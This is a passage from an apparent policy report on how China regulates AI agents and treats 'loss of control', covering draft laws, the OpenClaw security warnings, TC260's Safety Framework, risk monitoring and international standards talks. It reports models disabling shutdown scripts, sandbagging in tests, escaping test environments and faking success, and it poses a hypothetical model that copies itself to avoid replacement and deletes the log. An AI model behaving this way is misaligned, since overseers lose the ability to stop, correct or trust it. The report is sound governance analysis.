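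In April, scholars at Nanjing University released a 13-page draft "basic law" on AI, less than half the length of the two earlier proposals by other groups. The draft would leave most detail to later regulations but would classify AI used in finance, healthcare, courts and several other fields as high-risk. An agent that approved loans would fall into that class, regardless of what it said to the customer.

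Zhejiang University's draft deals with agents more directly. Its first version, published in October, also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin. On 7 November the university released a second version with detailed rules on an agent's authority, described in a Cover News report translated by Cowhig (2026). The user must be able to set the purpose of a task, the limits and duration of the agent's authority, and whether the agent may pass the task to another agent. If the task changes, the agent needs new permission. It may not expand its authority by reinterpreting the request or calling another tool.

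Li Wenlong, who co-wrote the draft, gives the example of a user who asks an AI to compare the prices of two restaurants. Under the draft, the AI would not be allowed to go on to order or pay. This rule would settle a question that the three agencies left open in item 6 of the Agent Opinions, and it would have helped the user whose assistant bought video-editing software when she had asked only for a comparison. The draft is still only a proposal by professors. In June, the legal scholar Ji Weidong had made a broader appeal in Caixin for legislation specifically on agents.

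Local governments may adopt AI safety rules before the national government does. In October, Outlook, a weekly magazine of the Xinhua news agency, described local AI legislation as a way to explore the path to national safety rules. Chinese lawmakers have long used local trials, which let them see how burdensome a duty is before they impose it nationwide.

The official position changed in 2026, from studying AI legislation in March to accelerating a comprehensive law by May, and the NDRC repeated the promise in July and November. The Standing Committee's plan for the year was more cautious. According to Legal Daily, the committee asked the relevant bodies to continue research and drafting, and would schedule a review depending on circumstances. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the laws the committee passed on 6 November covered subjects including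 corruption, public-interest litigation, Antarctica and water, but not AI. None of these official statements gives a date for an AI law.

### The OpenClaw episode

The spread of OpenClaw in early 2026 was the first real test of how Chinese authorities would react to a popular autonomous agent. OpenClaw, which Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster", is open-source software that users install themselves and connect to a model of their choice. It can then work with their files, accounts and other programs.

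The first official warning came quickly, on 5 February, when MIIT's vulnerability database reported "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of the software, according to AI Safety in China. Early that month, 13 Chinese companies also signed a set of safety commitments on agents, organised by the AI Industry Alliance, but the software kept spreading.

In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, issued a more detailed warning about malicious plug-ins, known security holes, misread instructions, and web pages with hidden text that could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which added the risk that the agent could spread misinformation. The phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and readers forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT warning more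 than 100,000 times on WeChat.

After issuing warnings, the authorities gave instructions. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide covering everything from installation and configuration to removal, including how to choose a cloud service to run the agent. The industry alliance tested cloud platforms and on 10 April issued guidelines for companies, with a self-inspection checklist for deployment, use and shutdown, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide* (2026).

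None of these steps banned OpenClaw or created a new penalty. The restrictions were recommendations on how people should run it. Promotion also continued. A photograph in Caixin shows engineers from Tencent Cloud's developer community installing OpenClaw for free for members of the public in Hangzhou on 30 May, more than two months after the state-security warning. Tencent Cloud sells computing services, so it had a commercial reason to help.

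Model filing did little to regulate software like OpenClaw, because people who run it at home assemble the agent themselves. The alliance's focus on cloud providers is therefore sensible, since they are among the few companies that can set safer defaults for thousands of users at once.

China's response to OpenClaw only partly fits "develop first, regulate later". Officials acted within weeks, describing specific attacks without waiting for a national scandal. But they relied on advice, and the Agent Opinions, issued three months after the first warning, added principles rather than enforceable duties. TC260 followed up by creating a dedicated AI safety working group on 20 March and naming agent safety among its priorities in April, although it had been working on agent standards before OpenClaw became popular.

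### Which description fits best

Geopolitechs characterises China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way" and contrasts it with pausing until rules are ready. The phrase describes the Agent Opinions and the official response to OpenClaw well, because officials encouraged use, issued warnings as problems appeared and left many of the details to standards. It is much less accurate for public chatbots, whose makers must pass a content test before deploying them, so it does not describe China's AI policy as a whole.

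Another interpretation is that China alternates between tightening and loosening regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links changes in AI policy to how confident China's leaders feel about the country's technology. They saw China as behind after ChatGPT appeared, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 surprised them and gave them new confidence. This explains some of the timing of China's rules. The algorithm rule came out of a crackdown on technology platforms at a time of strength, and regulators softened the generative AI rule when Chinese developers were struggling to catch up.

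Cycles explain 2025 and 2026 less well, because promotion and control grew together. The Carnegie Endowment itself notes that newly confident leaders pushed local governments to deploy AI faster and promised more AI laws. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping defended open-source AI and called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems, according to Trivium China (2026). Trivium considers Beijing an early and fast mover on AI regulation. The human-like rule is even harder to fit into a cycle, because the agencies loosened some of its articles and tightened others in the same four months.

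The third interpretation is that the state controls content closely and gives industry latitude elsewhere. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) supports the part about control. Graylin, who spoke to people in the industry and close to the regulators at the conference, concludes that the authorities focus mainly on information security and content, and that leading labs treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. These are impressions from one trip, but they match the contents of the filing tests and the enforcement record.

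Some Chinese insiders support the claim about latitude. In a 2025 article in *Science*, a group that included the lead drafters of two expert AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek argued that China's rules help innovation by focusing on service providers and exempting research and the open release of models. Company employees have an interest in presenting these exemptions as a strength, but the generative AI rule does exempt research and internal use. Regulators added that exemption between the draft and the final version.

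Test results from CAICT are consistent with this. In the first quarter of 2026, it tested agents that run on phones and other devices. According to AI Safety in China, the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Companies had done better on harmful content, which regulators had tested for and punished for years. The difference could also have a technical cause, since a dangerous task is often harder to recognise than a forbidden sentence.

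Control of content with latitude for industry is the best of the three descriptions, but "content" is too narrow, since a child's attachment to a virtual partner, a courier's delivery time and a hospital's use of a diagnostic agent are not matters of political speech. Regulators seem to act early and firmly where they expect a threat to political control or public order. They have also been strict about children, where few companies would want to oppose them in public. Where the likely victim is an adult who loses money or data, they have tended to start with guidance and leave the rest to general law.

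On this reading, how soon China adopts its next binding rule on agents will depend heavily on who gets hurt. Thousands of small mistaken payments might lead to another standard, while evening news reports of an agent emptying pensioners' accounts could lead to a departmental rule within months. If lawmakers adopted something like Zhejiang University's limits on an agent's authority before any such scandal, that would be good evidence against both this reading and the slogan.

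## How the rules treat loss of human control

Chinese officials use the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) both for an agent that malfunctions at work and for a future AI that nobody can stop. They use its opposite, "controllable", even more loosely. In DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Forkast, a trade publication, finds a preference for domestic technology in the Agent Opinions, which promote agents that work with domestic operating systems.

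### Three meanings of control

The oldest meaning of control is political control of information. A chatbot that gives a forbidden account of Chinese history is out of control in this sense, even if its developer can still switch it off. The filing tests and most recorded enforcement actions concern this kind of control.

Operational control is the ability of a user or company to direct an agent it has deployed. In the Agent Opinions, the three agencies list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The phrase's place in this list suggests a fault for an engineer to find and repair.

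The third meaning is human control over highly capable AI systems that might resist correction. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (James Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI evades its creators' control, acquires resources by itself, replicates and amasses power. The paper sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, which matches the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disasters.

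| Document | Information | Deployed agents | Highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deep synthesis and generative AI rules | Main concern | Barely | No |
| GB/T 45654-2025, the filing standard | Main concern | A few provisions | No |
| Human-like rule | Not the main concern | Partly: users must be able to leave | No |
| Ethics review measures | Partly: re-review of models that influence opinion | Yes: users' ability to intervene | Indirectly |
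| Agent Opinions | Partly | Main concern | No |
| MIIT notice on devices with agents | No | Yes | No |
| Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Achieving one kind of control doesn't ensure the others. For example, a model could answer every question about Chinese politics to a regulator's satisfaction and still disable the program meant to shut it down. The Safety Framework is the only document in the table that explicitly addresses all three kinds of control, but it also has the least legal force.

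### From a future scenario to present behaviour

In the first Safety Framework, TC260 wrote in September 2024 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained external resources, replicated itself, became self-aware and sought power. Such a system might compete with humans for control. A year later, according to The Straits Times, TC260 added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the start of this sequence. It also added preventing loss of control to the Safety Framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle was about threats to human survival.

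The third version brings part of the scenario into the present. TC260 now lists deviation from expected behaviour among the flaws of AI models themselves. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models received an order to shut down and kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
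- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real systems outside it in order to raise their scores.

TC260's experts go further in the preface, writing that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, as models learn and improve themselves recursively. They add that people might not be able to foresee and manage the speed and direction of its development.

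| Behaviour | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Possible in future | Possible after a leap in intelligence | Listed as a flaw of AI models |
| Self-replication | Possible in future | Possible after a leap in intelligence | Not among the examples of unintended behaviour |
| Seeking power | Possible in future | Possible after a leap in intelligence | Not among the examples of unintended behaviour |
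| Self-accelerating improvement | Not part of the scenario | A sudden leap | A tendency that has already appeared |

The third version keeps escape from human control itself as a "derivative" risk, the category for AI's wider effects on society. TC260 also treats autonomous cyberattacks as a separate risk of using AI, because an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and attack a computer system without anyone telling it to. Splitting the subject across three categories makes it harder to see as one problem. But engineers can't test for "competing with humans for control", and the split gives them specific behavior they can test, such as whether a model obeys a shutdown command.

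TC260 took its examples from reports from industry and gave no rates, so a company can't use the third version to estimate how often its own model is likely to misbehave.

### Countermeasures and risk grades

The second and third versions contain these measures against loss of control:

- a system of human control at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority" (2.0)
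- circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (2.0)
- a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response (3.0)
- timely action against risks to human survival and development (3.0)
- research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks (3.0)

The quoted phrases come from Sheehan and Singer, who analysed the second version. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when something crosses a preset limit, while one-click control lets a person stop it. Both need to be kept where the model can't change them. If a company stores the shutdown script where its agent can edit it, the agent can do what TC260 describes in its first example.

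TC260's three grading criteria (setting, level of intelligence and scale of use) fit unreleased research models badly. A model used only by 40 employees would rank low on scale and might rank low on setting too. Its grade would reflect the danger only if a high level of intelligence could outweigh low ranks on the other two.

Sheehan and Singer call the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They have some evidence for this. Within four months of the first Safety Framework's release, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and the standards on labelling AI content were in force a year after the release. Ten days after releasing the framework's second version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

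Labelling was an easy case, however, because the CAC already had a rule on synthetic content, companies understood what a label was, and inspectors could check for one by opening a file. A standard on loss of control would need tests that specialists are still developing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the annual editions also serve to maintain the CAC's influence over AI policy through TC260.

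### Xi Jinping's speech and its readers

In his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". He also called on officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to coordinate.

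Arcesati considers this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. He had used the phrase at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general. She still doubts that Chinese leaders share the concern of foreign safety researchers, who fear that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. By that definition, a civil servant who approves whatever an AI recommends has already lost some control, even if the system works as its designers intended.

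Other specialists saw more significance in the speech. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave prominence to "inherent and secondary" risks, which leaders used to mention briefly, if at all. She thinks officials saw the safety of the most advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind, and are revising that view as the gap closes. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects practical results, most likely more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release.

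Graylin and colleagues disagree among themselves. Paul Triolo, one of the four contributors, calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and reports that a leading safety researcher joked he could have written them himself. Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support from Chinese authorities. He expects them to be more interested in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

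These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Triolo spent much of his time with safety researchers and institutes, while Graylin drew on people in companies and close to the regulators. A leader's speech can strengthen the safety researchers and institutes well before it changes what Graylin's sources do.

The third Safety Framework provides better evidence of the speech's effect than either man's impressions. Xi asked for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to strengthen the line of security and prevent abuse. Two months later, TC260 repeated this list in the framework's principle on "preventing loss of control", in the same order and for the same purposes. Officials evidently treated Xi's words as an instruction, but companies don't have to follow the framework, so Schaefer's prediction of stricter rules remains unproven.

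### Whether ordinary limits are enough

Many Chinese specialists take loss of control seriously without accepting the most alarming accounts of it. Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University, told The Paper in September that AI is still essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. The legal scholar Zheng Youde, writing for Yicai the same month, argued that misbehaviour in particular tests doesn't prove that AI in general is out of control, and can't justify a halt to all research. He asked readers to separate what models have already done, how likely they are to do it again outside a test, and what governments should do about it.

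Zheng was also suspicious of the American AI companies that warned of danger in 2026 while they continued to race one another. He accepted that their warnings had a factual basis, but thought they might be using safety partly to strengthen their competitive position.

The engineering argument that loss of control is little cause for alarm rests on three kinds of limit. An agent has a quota, such as a maximum amount of money or computing time; it has permissions, so it can open some accounts and files but not others; and somebody can shut it down. A travel-booking agent that can spend 1,500 yuan, has no access to its company's servers and runs on a machine that an employee can unplug has no obvious way to seize power, whatever goals its model has. This is a good argument for most agents now on the market. It also fits the approach of the Agent Opinions, which rely mainly on authority, guardrails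 and the user's final say.

The reply is that these limits protect people only while they hold, and each has failed somewhere:

- **Quotas.** Ma's team found that AI systems sometimes reported success after changing the measure of success. An agent that can edit the record of its own spending could get around a spending limit in the same way.
- **Permissions.** In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had used an unknown vulnerability to leave a test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to Guangming Daily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.
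- **Shutdown.** TC260's examples include models that disabled the shutdown script.

Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, explains in 新华网 why the second kind of failure is so common. Developers sometimes write a limit into the model's instructions without technically blocking the action. Telling an agent not to go online, she writes, can't replace isolating it from the network, and telling it not to exceed its authority can't replace access controls. Even technical barriers may have software flaws or badly managed passwords, which models are getting better at finding.

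Guangming Daily reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found unauthorised behaviour in ten of 122 trials, about 8 percent, with 19 violations in total. In the most serious case, a model tried to trick a software project's maintainers into accepting malicious code. CAICT also ran tests to reproduce such behaviour, and Hu reports that some leading models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain conditions.

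An 8 percent rate in a test of hacking ability doesn't show what share of office agents will break into something. Hu notes that some of these evaluations ran without the safeguards in the public products, and that fetching published test answers does far less harm than breaking into a company's working systems. She also rejects the inference that the models are conscious or intend to deceive as a person does.

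But low failure rates can still matter at scale. Ma says researchers mostly solve 9,999 cases in 10,000, while the remaining one appears only in unusual circumstances and may be serious. If his illustrative figure were an actual failure rate, a platform's agents carrying out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

The two sides would mostly choose the same precautions. Hu wants protection that works independently of the model: isolated networks, the fewest permissions a task needs, outside audits, and human confirmation before an agent touches money, important data or production equipment. She would also repeat the assessment whenever an agent gets new tools or wider permissions. Ordinary limits built this way are probably enough for an agent that books travel. They are much less reassuring for a model that is better at finding software flaws than the people who built its limits,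 and those who argue for calm have no good answer to that problem.

### A medium-to-low priority

In November 2025 CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as a "medium-low priority". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rated the severity very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology low. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

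| Priority | CAICT's reasoning or example |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely risks that current systems already show |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries: likely, but less severe |
| Medium-low | Loss of control and self-awareness in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Uses that are still at the trial stage, or threats of limited scope |

CAICT's method makes sense for a ministry's research institute with a limited staff, but under it, low likelihood and immature technology together outweigh the worst possible harm. Preparing for that harm may take years, so the best time to start is before the risk scores high on all three factors.

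Two of the factors have also changed since the report. Less than a year after it appeared, Hu described models that break out of tests, invent false identities and alter records. An agent's overreach and the escape of a superhuman AI are different risks, and CAICT could argue that only the first has become more likely. But the same abilities contribute to both, so CAICT now has reason, on its own criteria, to rank loss of control higher.

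In line with its priorities, the institute tested what people might do with a model. Alongside the report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating nine as medium risk and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and models' malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values.

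### Monitoring and the release of model weights

Concordia AI runs a more regular check, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a Risk Index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. One of its earlier reports, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks the highest index any model had reached so far in each area. Over a year, this maximum rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyber offence and 17 percent for chemical risks.

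A single model can raise the maximum. If the previous record was 40 points and one developer released a model that scored 60, the maximum would rise by 50 percent even if every other model had become safer. The report found large differences between developers: the GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes.

The 2026 results are more worrying. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found that in the first quarter, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The Risk Index doesn't measure the probability of a disaster. The August increase also shouldn't be added to the earlier 50 percent, because the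 new version may measure risk differently.

Chinese law makes companies test for harmful content but not for loss of control, which may explain part of the stagnation. It can't explain all of it, because the platform also covers American models. Misuse may also be easier to fix than loss of control, since training a model to refuse a request for a weapon is easier than training it to respect every limit during a long task.

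In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute.

The following month, in a sign of caution, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, used a staged release for GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify it. Publication can't be reversed, and TC260 warns in the third Safety Framework that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. If testers find during the first stage that a model evades shutdown, the developer can still correct it before publishing the weights. After people have downloaded them, the developer can publish a better version but can't make everyone switch to it.

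Holding back weights also deprives defenders of useful tools. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2, the previous open model from Z.ai, because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful for the work. A defender can run an open model on its own machines without asking the developer's permission. A short delay for testing keeps most of this benefit, which makes it better than immediate publication or a ban. But the delay is voluntary, so a company could skip it for its next release.

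### What the law requires

Very little of this is binding. The table sets three possible duties against the rules now in force.

| Possible duty | Nearest binding provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous autonomy | Ethics committees must consider whether people can control a system | A required test for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown |
| Oversight of models used only inside a developer | Ethics review of research and development | A threshold for capability or computing power, and an official inspection before internal use |
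| Report loss-of-control incidents | Duties to report cybersecurity incidents and illegal content | A duty that covers dangerous behaviour as such |

None of the AI rules appears to require a developer to test whether its model will deceive evaluators, copy itself or resist shutdown. The tests under model filing and MIIT's November notice on devices cover other things. Expert re-review of highly autonomous systems comes closest to such a requirement, but it applies only where safety or health is at stake.

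China has organisations that could do the testing. Triolo singles out Shanghai AI Lab, which has built an extensive evaluation system but also trains large models that compete with those it might evaluate. He found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to examine an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, but China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

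The generative AI rule excludes research and services that aren't open to the public. It therefore doesn't cover a company's internal use of AI to build better AI, which is where the situation that worries TC260 in its preface would first arise. Ethics review can cover such work, but the developer's own committee usually makes the decision, and the ethics measures don't require outside expert review based on a model's capabilities alone.

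The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to report security incidents, so an agent that broke into another firm's servers would probably trigger a report. The duty to report depends on the damage to the network, and the report might not mention that the intruder was an AI acting without orders.

Suppose researchers at a Chinese company are testing an unreleased model. The model finds their plan to replace it, copies itself to another of the company's servers and deletes the log entry that recorded the copying. An engineer notices within an hour and removes the copy. The generative AI rule doesn't apply because the public has no access to the model. If the project is under ethics review, its leader must tell the committee about the new risk. But no one outside the company has suffered a breach, and the company could reasonably conclude that it has no cybersecurity incident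 to report. Other developers would then not learn about a failure that might also occur in their own models.

Hu has called for better incident reporting and for clear responsibility when companies conduct high-risk training and tests. Other measures would require a statute. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He calls this a "safety valve" and would attach strict conditions to prevent abuse. Regulators can already order a public service to stop, but Zhou's proposal would also cover models that nobody outside the company has used.

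## What China seeks in international rules and standards for agents

Outside its borders, China can't order a company to register an agent or ask a user's permission. Its officials, research institutes and companies instead try to shape the standards that foreign buyers and developers choose to follow. They want common ways to identify, connect and test agents, but also want each government to decide for itself how to regulate them.

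### The ITU's tests of what agents can do

China's clearest success so far is at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. On 16 March 2025 the ITU approved F.748.46, a voluntary standard, or "recommendation", for evaluating agents built on large models. ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025) lists three supporters, all Chinese: China Telecom, MIIT and a research institute in Nanjing. Chinese state media credited CAICT with leading the work, according to DigiChina's *How China talks about 'agentic AI'* (2025).

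The recommendation covers four capabilities: perception and cognition, planning, memory, and execution. An appendix gives formulae for common indicators. For an AI travel agent, an evaluator might check whether it reads a fare correctly, looks for flights before booking a hotel, remembers that the traveller likes aisle seats, and completes the purchase.

The ITU text uses its four headings to measure agents' ability, and none of them covers whether an agent had permission to act. An agent that correctly buys a ticket the user didn't request could still do well on execution. A year later, TC260 used almost the same headings to sort threats from agents.

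ITU approval is also limited evidence of international agreement. The agency approved F.748.46 through a fast procedure for technical texts, under which a draft can pass without a vote if members raise no substantive objections. The process took just under nine months from registration to approval, and many governments may never have studied the text.

ITU's *AI Agents* lists further work on platforms that host agents, customer service agents, smartphone agents and interoperability. The interoperability text would define common formats for tasks and messages so that agents from different developers could find one another and share work. Baidu and China Mobile support a separate benchmark, which is due in January 2028 according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents*. A benchmark would let buyers compare products, but this one is due nearly three years after F.748.46,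 when the agents on sale may be very different.

### ISO/IEC and the Linux Foundation

China has a harder time starting work on its proposals for agents in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country votes there through one national body, and a new project needs support and experts from several countries, so domestic supporters alone aren't enough.

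The committee's 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, already defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. This is much broader than the definition in the Agent Opinions. A heating controller that reads a thermometer and opens a valve might qualify, even if it has no memory. To make the five abilities in the Agent Opinions the international definition, China would have to persuade other countries to narrow a text they have already accepted.

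Many developers pay little attention to either body and use whichever open-source protocol is popular. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to look after several of these tools, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect an agent to other software. Huawei and Lenovo have joined as members, which gives them a chance to influence later versions. But the founding contributions came from American companies, so Chinese firms are mostly adopting foreign standards rather than exporting their own.

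### How a voluntary text gains force

Suppose a public hospital in Kenya wants an agent that books appointments. Its purchasing staff have never bought one, so they turn to an international recommendation, F.748.46, and ask every bidder for test results under it. This makes the recommendation a condition of the contract, although no law requires it. A Chinese supplier that helped write the tests will probably have its results ready, while a local start-up has to pay a laboratory and wait. The results show how capable each agent is, but not whether it will stop and ask before cancelling an operation.

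Trade law adds some pressure to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should base technical regulations on relevant ones unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement covers goods, so it would matter more for a phone with a built-in agent than for an agent that runs on a website.

Interoperability can be harder to resist than either. If the hospital's agent has to exchange bookings with clinics and insurers that all use one protocol, the hospital can't use a supplier whose protocol is better but incompatible. Early customers therefore effectively choose the protocol for later ones, which gives Chinese companies good reason to sell agents, phones and cloud services abroad before the standards are finished.

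### The July 2026 proposals

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the CAC and several other bodies put forward a global initiative for connecting agents across companies and countries. It binds nobody. According to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, its sponsors want countries to cooperate on:

- methods of identifying agents, technical interfaces and communication rules
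- shared infrastructure that doesn't tie users to one company or platform
- cybersecurity and ethical safeguards from design to operation
- clearer rules for transferring data across borders
- technical, financial and training support for developing countries

Much of this extends what China has begun at home with digital identities and the GB/Z 185-2026 documents. The hard question is who would run the registers, because the operator could learn which agents deal with each other. A service that several countries managed jointly would therefore be very different from one in which foreign agents applied for a Chinese identity code. CADE mentions human dignity and ethical requirements among the safeguards, but nothing like the three classes of decision in the Agent Opinions. Judging by that description, the CAC is more interested in spreading ways to connect agents than in spreading limits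 on their authority.

The initiative also has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Governments could accept the same technical standards whether or not they censor their agents' answers. This makes the initiative easier to accept and protects China's own content rules from foreign criticism.

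The other two agencies behind the Agent Opinions were involved in separate plans released the same day. The NDRC and other departments published a cooperation plan with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). MIIT helped guide a plan on AI ethics, whose drafters placed it within the framework of the UN's Pact for the Future, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*.

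### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an institution that could promote such plans. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. The signatories make up about 15 percent of the UN's members.

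Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies haven't been very successful, but she thinks this offer is more attractive than most because many countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules written without them. She wants to see a broader range of members before she calls it a success.

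Another reason for doubt, according to Costigan, is that few people will believe China would put diversity and equality ahead of its own political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models. Beijing seems unlikely to support that project, even though its officials call for respect for other cultures.

The organisation will matter most for agents if it gives members practical help. A small country that has no laboratory for testing agents might accept one, and with it the test methods its staff are taught. The Beijing developer Zhipu tried something similar in March 2025, when it announced an "international alliance" for autonomous AI models, meant to include ten countries from South-East Asia and China's Belt and Road programme.

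### Talks with the United States

China's talks with the United States concern dangerous incidents and military use more than technical standards. In September 2026, the two sides discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion, according to 央视新闻. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

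Xi Jinping and Donald Trump then held a summit in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with an AI dialogue to follow in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

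The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. The clearest result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both concern military decisions, so neither would affect a civilian agent, such as one that books hotels.

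Trump also opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen gathering, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An alert channel suits both positions because it doesn't require either country to change its rules.

The channel could be useful if, for example, criminals hijacked thousands of Chinese shopping agents and used them to attack an American bank. Chinese officials could quickly explain that the state had not ordered the attack, and share what they knew about the flaw the criminals had exploited. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would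 happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

A gap in Chinese law also limits the channel. Officials can only pass on incidents they know about, and a developer may have no duty to tell them when an unreleased model misbehaves. Requiring developers to report loss-of-control incidents to Chinese authorities would therefore improve the channel more than another summit statement would.

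### The Agent Opinions beside Singapore's framework and the EU AI Act

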